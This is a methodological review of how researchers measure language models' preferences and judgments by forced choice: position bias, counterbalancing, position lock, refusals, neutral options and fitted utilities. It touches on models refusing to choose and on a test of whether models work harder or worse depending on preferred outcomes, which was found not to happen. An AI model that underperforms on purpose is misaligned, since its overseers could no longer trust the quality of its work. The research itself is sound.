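In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of a rubric's score levels affects ratings. Six open-weight models judged 2,816 items from four datasets of chatbot answers, stories and summaries. Each model rated every item ten times on a five-point rubric, with the levels in a different order each time. Five of the orders were rotations of 1-2-3-4-5, such as 2-3-4-5-1, and the other five were rotations of the reverse, so every score appeared twice in every position. A judge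 that ignored position would therefore choose each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the items.

Most of the judges departed from this, though not all in the same direction. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last level in the list 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the last 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. Changing the number of levels did not remove the bias. For five of the six judges it was weakest with three or five levels, and for Gemma-3-27B it roughly doubled when the scale went from five levels to nine. A finer scale may therefore add position bias as well as detail.

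The order of the criteria also affected scores. Xu and colleagues asked judges to score each story on six criteria and each summary on four, and rotated the order of the criteria. In 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended significantly on where the criterion stood in the prompt. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst position ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and the dataset. The largest gap was 0.80 points.

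Shifts of this size can change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers to each prompt twice, once with the score levels in the standard order and once with scores averaged over the ten balanced orders. The top answer differed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias probably doesn't explain all of these changes, because GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. Ties may also contribute. Ten ratings of an answer in the same order are nearly identical, so candidates may often tie on the same whole number, and averaging over different orders breaks such ties.

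Averaging over orders also brought ratings closer to those of human raters, mainly for strongly biased judges. It did significantly better than ten ratings in the standard order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and significantly worse in none. A perfectly balanced set of orders was rarely better than random ones. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%, while repeating the standard order ten times gave only 8%. A designer with a limited budget should therefore use a few different orders instead of repeating one.

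Changes to the prompt helped less. Telling the model to ignore the order of the options left the bias at 99% of its original strength. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it to 66%. Raising the sampling temperature made no difference.

### Averaging over the two orders

The standard correction for pairs is counterbalancing, which presents each pair in both orders equally often. The result depends on how the researcher combines the two orders. Suppose a model prefers a debugging task to a kettle task by 1 unit of log-odds, and whichever task comes first gains 2 units.

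| | Log-odds of choosing debugging | Debugging's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging first | 1 + 2 = 3 | 95% |
| Debugging second | 1 − 2 = −1 | 27% |
| Average of the win rates | | 61% |
| Average of the log-odds | (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 | 73% |

The true preference corresponds to a win rate of 73%. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders recovers it exactly because the bonus for coming first cancels out. Half the difference between the two log-odds is the bonus, (3 − (−1)) / 2 = 2. Averaging the win rates gives only 61%, because a win rate can't rise above 100%. When debugging comes first, the bonus raises its win rate by 22 points, from 73% to 95%, but when the kettle comes first, the same bonus lowers debugging's win rate by 46 points, to 27%.

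*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds in general under the same statistical model. If there is any position bonus and any preference, the average win rate is closer to 50% than the true win rate, but the preferred item always stays ahead. Averaging win rates is therefore enough to find which of two items a model prefers. It is less reliable for comparing how strongly different models prefer something. A model with the same preference as the first model but no position bonus would average 73%, so it would look more decisive even though only their position biases differ.

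Averaged win rates also no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose the kettle leads a translation by 1 unit too, so that debugging leads the translation by 2. With the same position bonus, the averaged win rates are 61% for each 1-unit lead and 74% for the 2-unit lead. Bradley–Terry predicts 71% for the 2-unit lead, given the two 61% figures. The respondent's underlying preferences do follow the model, so the discrepancy comes from the averaging. It is small here, and Cai and colleagues note that a Bradley–Terry fit to averaged data can still be a good approximation.

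Averaging log-odds fails when a win rate is 0% or 100%, because its log-odds are infinite. A common fix adds half a choice to each option's count, but the estimate then depends on the number of repetitions. Suppose a model chooses debugging 20 times out of 20 when it comes first and 8 times out of 20 when it comes second. The adjusted log-odds are 3.71 and −0.39, which average to 1.66, or a win rate of 84%. With 200 repetitions per order and the same percentages, the estimate rises to 94%. Reading the probabilities the model assigns to the two answer letters can avoid this problem, if the provider reveals them and they are not too close to 0 or 1.

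Averaging the two orders also fails when the bonus depends on which item comes first. Suppose debugging gains 3 units from coming first but the kettle gains only 1, and the true preference is still 1. The log-odds of choosing debugging are then 4 in one order and 0 in the other. They average to 2, which suggests a win rate of 88%. A true preference of 2 with a bonus of 2 for both tasks would produce the same log-odds, so the researcher cannot tell the two cases apart however often they repeat this pair. A bonus that differs between pairs still cancels if it is the same for both items within each pair and the researcher averages the log-odds of each pair separately.

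### Position lock

As the position bonus grows, the average win rate approaches 50%. With a bonus of 4, the model above would choose debugging 99% of the time when it comes first and 5% when it comes second, for an average of 52%. In the extreme case, called position lock, a model returns the same letter in both orders, so its average is exactly 50%. Counterbalancing therefore removes the false preference created by position, but it makes a position-locked model look the same as one that considers both options and has no preference.

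For example, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered the small model Qwen3-4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the first option could meet. The model chose the option that would arrive too late 47% to 53% of the time. A closer analysis showed that the position of the options was driving the answers, although the near-even split looks like uncertainty.

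Won and colleagues studied how position lock affects tests of a model's values. They wrote 18 dilemmas in which no rule decides the answer, such as loyalty against fairness or competition against cooperation. Nine models from five companies answered each dilemma 40 times in Korean, with a single letter and with the options in each order 20 times. The researchers calculated two figures for every model:

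- The concentration index shows how far the model's choices depart from an even split. For each dilemma, it takes the distance between 50% and the share of answers for one side, and doubles it. The average over the 18 dilemmas is 0 if every share is 50% and 1 if the model always chooses the same side of each dilemma.
- The lock fraction is the share of dilemmas in which the most frequent letter is the same in both orders.

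On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. Because the options swapped places in half the trials, this gave each side a share of exactly 50%. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped and chose the same side 93% of the time. Six of the nine models had concentration indices between 0.77 and 0.95 and locked onto one letter on at most four dilemmas. The other three had much lower indices and, judged by those alone, would have seemed to lack firm values.

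Won and colleagues then retested those three models directly through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs), first without reasoning and then with it. They had originally reached the Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program, which adds its own instructions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through a client that left it little room to reason. They also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 for comparison. The table gives each model's concentration index, with the number of locked dilemmas out of 18 in brackets.

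| Model | Original client | Direct API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (11) | 0.66 (7) | 0.64 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (9) | 0.79 (5) | 0.67 (3) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 (18) | No valid reading | 0.63 (4) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 (1) | 0.85 (2) | 0.76 (1) |

Whether DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus 4.8 appeared neutral thus depended heavily on how the researchers reached them. Won and colleagues claim only that the low readings in the first column cannot count as evidence of neutrality, not that the last column shows the models' true values. Even in the first column, Opus 4.8 was not neutral throughout, with an index of 0.17 on the 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other seven.

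Some apparent locks are due to chance. If a model answers at random, 20 draws in one order have a 41.2% chance of producing a majority for A, the same chance of producing a majority for B, and otherwise end in a tie. The chance of the same majority letter in both orders is therefore 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or about six dilemmas out of 18. DeepSeek's 18 locked dilemmas are far above the number expected by chance. A random model would lock on at least 11 dilemmas, as Opus 4.8 did, less than 2% of the time. It would lock on at least nine, as Sonnet 5 did, about 12% of the time, so Won and colleagues treat Sonnet 5 as undecided.

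Across the nine models, the lock fraction and the concentration index correlated at −0.986. Won and colleagues warn against treating this as a discovery, because the correlation partly follows from how the index is calculated. A locked dilemma has a share near 50% and adds almost nothing to the index, so a model locked on 11 of 18 dilemmas can hardly have an index above 7/18, or about 0.39. Won and colleagues base their conclusion on the repeated measurements instead.

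The cause of the locks is less certain. The index rose for both Claude models when the researchers switched from the original client to the API. Reasoning was off before and after the switch, so it can't explain the rise. Adding a typical agent's instructions to the API prompts shifted both models' choices, but it didn't make Opus 4.8's answers resemble those it gave through the original client. It is also unclear how much reasoning contributed to the later fall from seven locked dilemmas to four, because Opus 4.8 reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts even at the highest setting.

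Newer models are also locked on some dilemmas. In a separate run with reasoning enabled, Claude Opus 5 was locked on three dilemmas, and three other Claude models were locked on four each. These counts are below the chance floor, so they may come from dilemmas on which the models have no clear preference. With English questions, Opus 5 was locked on at most one dilemma at every level of reasoning effort the researchers requested.

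Software that misreads answers can also create a false lock. On one dilemma, Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of 40 draws, with replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The original program searched these replies for any A or B and recorded the letter as a choice, which made the dilemma look locked. Won and colleagues found the error because they had saved the full replies. They then counted only answers that began with A or B.

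Won and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses a concentration index publish the lock fraction beside it, compare that fraction with the chance floor, and give a separate index for the dilemmas without a lock. Disagreements between models are more robust than the index because a locked model sits at 50%, so it can't appear firmly opposed to another model. After Won and colleagues excluded shares within 10 points of 50%, many disagreements remained, mostly between models from different companies.

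The same model's position lock can vary between tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "B" in 95% of draws on the dilemmas but had little position bias when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge*. Haiku 4.5 was locked on only one dilemma but had a very strong position bias on the summaries. Researchers therefore have to check for position effects with the same prompts, client and settings as in the actual measurement.

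### Estimating the bias or discarding inconsistent pairs

Instead of cancelling the position bonus pair by pair, a researcher can add it to the scoring model. Cai and colleagues do this in DIAL, a method that combines the verdicts of several judges with a smaller number of human votes. For each judge,

ln( P(A over B) / P(B over A) ) = s(A) − s(B) + b if A comes first, and s(A) − s(B) − b if A comes second

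Here, s is an item's score and b is the judge's position bonus, which is negative if the judge favours the second position. Fitting the model to all the comparisons estimates the scores and the bonus together.

A position bonus can be estimated even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose a judge gives answers A, B and C equal scores but adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever comes first, and the pairs are shown as A before B, B before C and A before C. The first answer then wins each comparison with log-odds of 2. Without a bonus, A's lead of 2 over B and B's lead of 2 over C would imply that A leads C by 4. The observed lead is only 2, and only a bonus of 2 with equal scores fits all three results.

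The argument relies on the Bradley–Terry rule for multiplying odds. If the judge's choices violate that rule for some other reason, the violation may be counted as position bias. Comparing each pair in both orders avoids this risk. Some designs also make the bonus impossible to estimate. If a developer always shows a new model's answer first and an older model's answer second, a position bonus can't be distinguished from higher quality in the new models. Swapping the order of some pairs solves this problem.

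Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on three datasets of human preferences, using five judges known to be sensitive to order. When only 5% of the comparisons appeared in the swapped order, a model that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while DIAL's accuracy stayed stable. Adding eight artificial judges that responded only to position did not destabilize DIAL's accuracy either, but it made a version without the position bonus less accurate. DIAL's advantage therefore does not come only from its use of human votes.

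However, a single bonus per judge assumes that position affects the judge in the same way for every kind of text. GPT-5.4-mini favoured whichever reading passage came first but whichever essay came second, so a bonus estimated from both kinds of text would describe neither. Separate bonuses would help, though each requires enough comparisons of that kind of text. Xu and colleagues applied the same approach to rubrics, fitting a term for each position in the list of score levels, and found a significant position effect in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

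A simpler remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and discard those where the verdict changes. The table compares the four methods for the model with a preference of 1 and a bonus of 2.

| Method | Estimated win rate (true value 73%) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average the win rates | 61% | Understates preferences, more so for models with a larger bonus |
| Average the log-odds | 73% | Undefined at 0% or 100% |
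| Estimate a position bonus | 73% | Assumes Bradley–Terry and a single bonus for all pairs |
| Discard inconsistent pairs | 88% | Overstates preferences and loses data |

The figure is 88% because the researcher keeps only the pairs in which the model chooses the same option both times. If the two answers are independent, the model chooses debugging twice with a probability of 0.95 × 0.27, or 26%, and the kettle twice with a probability of 0.05 × 0.73, or 3%. The researcher discards the other 71% of the pairs, and debugging wins 88% of those that remain. In log-odds, the result is (1 + 2) + (1 − 2) = 2, twice the true preference. The bonus cancels out, so halving the log-odds would give the right answer, but reporting the 88% directly makes the preference look much stronger than it is.

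Counting inconsistent pairs as ties keeps them in the data. If a tie is half a win for each side, the result is the same 61% as averaging the win rates. Ties can be common. In *WARP* (2026), which follows this procedure, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties in 46% of comparisons. When the study's five judges showed a preference, they agreed on its direction 85% to 100% of the time. These agreement rates are not representative of all pairs, because they exclude the pairs on which the judges were least stable.

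Discarding pairs whose verdict changes after a swap removes mostly close pairs. On the reading passages, Brocai and Becker found that GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict after a swap for 66% of the pairs that human raters placed closest together and 96% of those they placed furthest apart. The remaining pairs are therefore an easier test, on which any judge will look more accurate.

Some benchmarks instead count inconsistent pairs as errors. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), judges had to pick the correct one of two mathematical proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 picked correctly 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second, but only 59.8% of the time in both orders. The 59.8% needs a different baseline from the other two figures, because a judge that guesses at random is right in both orders 25% of the time, and a judge that always picks the same position never is.

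Whether inconsistent verdicts matter depends on the purpose of the measurement. In Brocai and Becker's experiment, the small model Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the pairs of reading passages. Yet the ranking built from its verdicts correlated at 0.68 with the human ranking, almost the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict on 78%. A flip between two nearly equal passages hardly affects a ranking, but a flip between a very easy and a very hard one does. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the share of stable verdicts among the pairs furthest apart correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking. The share among all pairs correlated at 0.56, which was not statistically significant.

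## Measuring a model's preferences by forced choice

To measure a model's preferences by forced choice, a researcher chooses a set of items, pairs them and writes a question. The researcher then asks the question repeatedly, with each pair in both orders, and decides how to treat refusals. Finally, the researcher fits a utility to each item and checks whether the utilities predict choices left out of the fit. Each step can be done in different ways, some of which change the conclusion.

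In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues argued that language models have coherent preferences. Their method is a useful example because later researchers have reused or questioned most of its steps. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on newer models and then tested whether the preferences affected the models' work. *Mind the Gap* added neutral options. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, varied the wording of the question. The table shows how each study collected its choices.

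| Study | Items | Pairs | Answers per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 events and states of the world | A sample that favours close pairs | Both orders, usually ten answers to each prompt |
| Zhou and Ackerman | 136 to 168 outcomes in each of four domains | An adaptive sample | Both orders, with no randomness in the output |
| *Mind the Gap* | 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness | All 120 | Both orders, five wordings |
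| Blumer and colleagues | About 200 numbers, first names or invented city names | About 200, with each item in two | Both orders, 50 wordings |

### Choosing items and pairs

The items being compared determine which preferences the utilities describe. The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* include receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and an asteroid devastating the Earth, so the utilities describe preferences about states of the world, many of which the model could never bring about. If the items are tasks, the utilities describe preferences about the model's own work. A model could rank world events very consistently without having any settled preference between debugging and writing about kettles.

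Items often differ in more ways than the researcher intends. In experiments by Blumer and colleagues, five models chose the larger of two numbers 70% to 79% of the time. Four of the five also chose first names that start with a vowel over names that don't about three times in four. A researcher who compares tasks might similarly measure a preference for short descriptions by accident. One remedy is to use pairs that differ in a single feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. Blumer and colleagues used such pairs to check estimates from their original data. The estimates predicted the new win rates well, with correlations of 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names.

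The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items. Sixteen values form only 120 pairs, but 500 outcomes form 124,750. Asking about each of those in both orders, ten times per order, would take almost 2.5 million questions. Mazeika and colleagues therefore selected pairs in stages:

1. They started with random pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, collected the model's choices and fitted utilities.
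2. From the remaining pairs, they selected those whose fitted utilities were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far.
3. They asked the model about these pairs, fitted the utilities again and returned to the second step.

This avoids wasting questions on pairs with an obvious answer, such as the kayak and the asteroid. Mazeika and colleagues report that it gave more accurate results than random sampling with the same number of questions. However, the model's preferences are closer on the selected pairs than on average, so a statistic calculated directly from them, such as how often the model repeats its choice, would make it look less decisive than it is across all pairs. An optional last step fills in the missing pairs with the fitted model's confident predictions. These predictions are not new evidence, so researchers should leave them out of any test of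 coherence.

Blumer and colleagues arranged their items in a random circle and compared each item only with its two neighbours. This was enough to test whether a feature such as size or spelling influences choices across the whole set, but not to rank the individual items reliably.

### Wording the question

Mazeika and colleagues present two outcomes and ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must reply with only "A" or "B". *Mind the Gap* instead asks which of two values should generally take priority when they conflict, which is a question about what is right rather than about the model's preferences. A person can believe that honesty should come before kindness and still prefer a kind lie, and a model's answers to the two questions might differ in the same way.

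Wordings that seem equivalent can also produce different choices. Blumer and colleagues used a language model to produce 50 versions of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" Win rates differed between versions by more than chance in 12 of 14 combinations of model and item set, and both exceptions involved Gemini 3 Flash. The wording accounted for between 1% and 20% of the variance in outcomes. Some of the effects have an obvious cause. When asked which item it would "put first", the model mostly chose the name that came first in the alphabet. Others have no obvious cause, such as the unusual results for a prompt that simply asked the model to identify its preferred option.

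*Utility Engineering* seems to contradict this. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the phrasing and the option labels, and inserted the questions into long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. The difference probably comes from the items. The outcomes in this study range from a global catastrophe to a gift of $500,000, so the correlation mostly reflects large gaps that a paraphrase is unlikely to reverse. Two first names have no such gap between them, so a slight effect of wording can decide the choice. A ranking can therefore be stable as a whole while the order of neighbouring items depends on the phrasing. Researchers can show which parts of a ranking are stable by using several wordings and reporting how much each item's score varies between them.

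### Order, repetition and refusals

If a model answers "A" in both orders, Mazeika and colleagues average the two answers and record a 50–50 split. They treat this as indifference, arguing that models have learned to express it by always choosing the same letter when the format doesn't let them state it. Their main example is GPT-4o's choice between a car and a sum of money. The model chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, the car in both when it was $1,000, and "A" in both when it was $3,000. They also found that averaging the orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices on new pairs.

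A simple position bias would produce both results, because a model usually chooses the same position in both orders when even a real preference is weaker than the bias. The flip at $3,000 therefore shows only that any preference GPT-4o had was weaker than its position bias. Averaging would improve the predictions in either case, because utilities alone cannot explain an effect of position. Researchers could test the indifference explanation by asking about the same pairs again with a neutral option, which an indifferent model should choose mainly on the pairs where it had flipped.

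Repeating the question shows how much the answers vary. Mazeika and colleagues usually collected ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1. Changing the temperature hardly affected the average utilities, with correlations above 0.99, but the number of answers mattered more for GPT-4o. Zhou and Ackerman used a temperature of 0 and describe this as the setting in *Utility Engineering*, although that paper's appendix gives 1. At a temperature of 0, a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. When a pair is presented in both orders, the share of answers choosing a given option can then only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the data show much less about how strong each preference is.

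Some answers don't choose either option. Zhou and Ackerman count an answer that their software can't interpret as half a vote for each option. Suppose a model chooses debugging 60 times and the kettle 20 times, and refuses 20 times. Splitting the refusals gives debugging a win rate of 70% and a lead of 0.85 on the Bradley–Terry scale, while discarding them gives it a win rate of 75% and a lead of 1.10.

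The difference is larger when refusals concentrate on particular items. If a model refuses mainly when both tasks are harmful, splitting the refusals makes all harmful tasks look equally bad, while discarding the refusals leaves too little data to rank those tasks. A researcher can also restrict the model's output to the letters A and B. This produces a complete set of choices, but the set will include some that the model would otherwise have declined to make.

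### Fitting the utilities and testing them

After fitting the utilities, the researcher tests them on held-out pairs, which were not used in the fit. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of these pairs in which the model more often chose the item with the higher utility. The researcher has to hold out all the answers about a pair, because if some stay in the fitting data, high accuracy may only show that the model gives the same answer when asked again.

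Zhou and Ackerman fitted the Thurstone model to seven language models' choices in four domains. Three domains involved saving different numbers of people or animals, grouped by religion, nationality or species, and the fourth consisted of political policies. They held out 5% of the pairs in each domain (459 to 701 pairs). Accuracy on the held-out pairs averaged 0.944 over the 28 combinations of model and domain, and ranged from 0.889 to 1.000.

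A model with fairly coarse preferences could still produce an accuracy of 0.944. Suppose it sorts the items into nine equal groups, always chooses the item from the better group, and picks at random when both items are in the same group. About one pair in nine falls within a group, and the utilities predict half of those correctly, so the overall accuracy is about 94%. The fit would still assign each item its own score, even though the model has no preferences within a group.

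High accuracy can also come from a simple rule. Accuracy was highest for religions, averaging 0.986. For all seven models, the three highest-ranked outcomes in that domain involved saving 1,000 people, and the three lowest-ranked involved saving one. Much of the fit therefore reflects a preference for saving more people, which is weak evidence of how the models value members of different religions.

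Accuracy also measures only whether the utilities put the items in the right order. If the utilities predict that debugging will beat the translation 84.5% of the time and the true rate is 55%, the prediction still counts as correct. Researchers who want to interpret the distances between items should compare the predicted win rates with the observed ones.

### From utilities to claims about values

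Mazeika and colleagues based their claim of coherence on trends across models. Larger models made more decisive choices, their preferences formed circles less often, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of random sets of three outcomes formed a circle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce.

They also tested whether the distances between utilities were meaningful. If they are, a lottery with an even chance of $100 or nothing should have a utility halfway between those of its two outcomes. The gap between lotteries' fitted utilities and the values expected from their outcomes shrank as models became more capable. In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time,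 so the utilities had some predictive value outside the A/B format.

The most striking claims in *Utility Engineering* concern exchange rates between lives. For each country X, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of outcomes involving different numbers of people:

U(N people from X) = a(X) × ln(N) + b(X)

Setting two countries' curves equal shows how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in the other. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The model never stated this rate, and Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny valuing nationalities differently when asked directly.

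The calculation can turn modest differences in utility into extreme exchange rates. Suppose two countries' utility curves have the same slope and one is 1.15 units higher. With a slope of 1, the exchange rate is e^1.15, or about 3 to 1. With a slope of 0.5, it is e^2.3, or about 10 to 1. A model that responds only weakly to the number of lives will therefore seem to value nationalities very unequally. Anyone reporting an exchange rate should also report the slope and its uncertainty, and ask the model directly about pairs near the supposed point of indifference.

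### Anthropic's task-preference tests

For the 2025 system card of its Claude 4 models, Anthropic used forced choice to study which tasks Claude Opus 4 preferred. The company gave the model pairs of tasks, asked which one it would rather complete, and converted the choices into Elo scores. The tasks ranged from writing a guide for building a cheap water filter to developing a lethal virus. Two additional items let the model opt out or do anything it liked. Opus 4's strongest preference was to avoid harmful tasks. It also preferred free choice to ordinary tasks, though less strongly, and weakly preferred easier tasks to harder ones. The subject of a task made no measurable difference.

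Anthropic set the score of opting out to zero, which gives the scale a meaningful zero point that choices between tasks alone can't provide. A negative score means the model would usually rather not do the task. However, this assumes the model treats opting out as a real alternative. Training to be helpful might lead it to choose almost any harmless task over doing nothing, which would give those tasks positive scores whether or not the model likes them.

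Anthropic continued these tests in 2026, and its system cards for Claude Mythos Preview (April) and Claude Opus 4.8 (May) both have sections on task preferences. The 3,600 synthetic tasks in the Mythos Preview test form almost 6.5 million pairs, so the results depend on how Anthropic sampled the pairs. Both cards also examine trade-offs involving changes meant to improve the model's welfare. In the Mythos Preview card, these changes compete with values the model acquired in training. Such trade-offs are more demanding than a choice between two tasks because the model has to give up one thing it supposedly values to get another.

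### Allowing the model not to choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues interpret the decisiveness of large models as a sign that they have preferences about most things. But their prompt allows only "A" or "B", so a model that would rather not choose can show this only by refusing or giving inconsistent answers. When *Mind the Gap* offered neutral options, even the most decisive of its 24 models used them for nearly half of the questions about values. The two papers used different items, so this doesn't refute *Utility Engineering*, but it shows how much of a model's decisiveness can come from the format.

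*Mind the Gap* also tested how neutral options affect the relation between stated and revealed preferences. The stated preferences came from direct questions about pairs drawn from 16 values. The revealed preferences came from 3,000 dilemmas by Chiu and colleagues, in which an AI system must choose between two actions that serve different values. Choosing an action counted as a win for the values behind it and a loss for those behind the alternative. The "revealed" preferences are therefore also answers to questions, about hypothetical situations, rather than observed behaviour. For each model, the study ranked the values by both methods and calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings.

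| Direct questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral options | Forced choice | Much higher across models, rising from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral options | Neutral options | Near zero or negative for many models |

According to *Mind the Gap*, the correlation rises in the second condition because neutral options filter out weak preferences. When a model has to choose between two values it considers equally important, its answer adds noise to the ranking. If it can decline, only the stronger preferences remain, and these agree better with its choices in the dilemmas. This is plausible, but neutral options might also change which value a model chooses when it does choose. Researchers could separate the two effects by recalculating the forced-choice ranking using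 only the pairs for which the model chose a value when it could have declined. If filtering is the cause, the correlation should rise with this ranking too.

The collapse in the third condition results partly from discarding neutral answers. Some models declined to choose in nearly all the dilemmas, so their revealed rankings depended on the few unusual ones in which they did choose. The same can happen with the direct questions. The 16 values form 240 ordered pairs. With five wordings, that gives 1,200 answers, and each value appears in 150 of them. If 90% of the answers are neutral, each value has an average of 15 decisive answers left. If 99% are neutral, it has one or two. *Mind the Gap* excluded models with more than 99% neutral answers from the correlations, but a model just below that limit would still have a ranking based on very few answers. A near-zero correlation for such a model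 doesn't show that its stated values and its choices conflict.

Discarding neutral answers can distort a ranking even when many answers remain overall. A value that wins its only two decisive comparisons has a 100% win rate and ranks above one that wins 60 out of 70, although the evidence for the second is much stronger. The ranking also leaves out how often the model takes a side. A model that puts privacy ahead of creativity in 5% of its answers and declines to choose in the rest would look the same as one that always puts privacy first.

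Counting neutral answers as half a win keeps this information. With 90% neutral answers, even a value that won every decisive comparison would score only 55%, which shows that the model rarely takes sides. The scores will then be close together, and many of the differences won't be statistically significant. A scoring model with a separate band for neutral answers can estimate both the order of the values and the tendency to answer neutrally. Whatever the method, a preference ranking is hard to interpret unless the rate of neutral answers is reported with it.

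*Mind the Gap* then instructed each model to follow its own stated ranking in the dilemmas. This rarely brought the ranking implied by the model's choices closer to its stated one, and for the Claude models the correlation between the two fell. This suggests that the models had not simply overlooked their stated values.

### Utilities as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They asked the seven models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three judge models then compared the two texts in both orders without being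 told which outcome each prompt had offered.

The researchers also tested whether anything else in the prompt affected the quality of the texts. The table shows the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that the first version named won.

| Versions compared | Share won by the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| With or without an instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
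| "World-class" or "skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The preferred outcomes had no detectable effect on quality, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant improvement. Instructing the models to make an effort significantly improved quality in 25 of the 28, so the models were capable of better work and the judges could recognise it.

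Zhou and Ackerman also looked for signs that the incentives had been too weak. Larger gaps in utility did not lead to significantly more wins. Texts written for a high-utility outcome were no better than those from the ordinary prompt, though the effort instruction had produced better texts than that prompt. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either. However, the judges declared a tie in 54% of the 8,400 comparisons between high-utility and low-utility outcomes, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The study also left out the most capable models available.

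These results show that a high utility in forced choices is not enough to make an outcome work as an incentive. They don't show that the models have no preferences. A professional translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well whichever receives the fee. Many of the low-utility outcomes were also good ones, such as saving one person instead of 1,000, so they gave the models little reason to do worse. Harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the texts, which suggests that the models took the promised consequences into account at least sometimes. But that effect may come from training against assisting with harm, and Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes without using the models' own rankings.

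Zhou and Ackerman conclude that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. Their experiment supports this only for concerns about how much effort a model puts into a task. An AI agent that has to choose between two actions, or recommend one to a user, faces a situation much closer to the original forced choice. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

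### What a good fit shows

A single ranking can summarise a model's answers well even if it has nothing to do with preference. Blumer and colleagues measured consistency by finding the ranking that matched as many of a model's choices as possible and counting the choices that contradicted it. Only 0.2% of choices contradicted the ranking when the model was asked which of two numbers it would "put first", most likely because it was sorting the numbers by size. When it was asked which number it would "personally fancy", a third of the choices contradicted the best ranking, even though this wording came closer to asking about a preference.

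The ranking may also belong to a character the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues used the same forced-choice procedure to simulate politicians, with prompts such as "You are Joe Biden." The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The procedure can therefore produce plausible utilities that aren't the model's own. Without such a prompt, the answers may reflect the assistant character the model learned in training. Whether that character's preferences count as the model's is partly a question of definition, so collecting more forced choices can't settle it.

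Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple linear predictors, called probes, to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it processed a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. This makes it unlikely that the models improvise each answer from the particular pair and its wording. But a model also needs to represent how desirable an outcome is to predict what people would say about it, so the probes don't show that the model itself wants the outcome.

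The utilities still predict a model's answers when questions are translated or open-ended and, according to Slama and colleagues, its advice on donations. This suggests that they describe more than a way of answering one question. However, they don't predict how much effort a model makes. The evidence fits best with a model that evaluates outcomes fairly consistently when it has to choose or advise, but doesn't pursue the outcomes it ranks highly in everything it does. Developers can use these utilities to predict what an AI agent will recommend, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the model has desires, or whether satisfying its preferences would be good for it.

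A control question would help narrow down the explanation. The researcher can repeat the procedure with the same pairs but ask which outcome most people would prefer, or which sounds more positive. If the new utilities match the old ones almost exactly, the original question probably measured the model's knowledge of what people value. If they differ consistently across wordings, something specific to the model remains to be explained.

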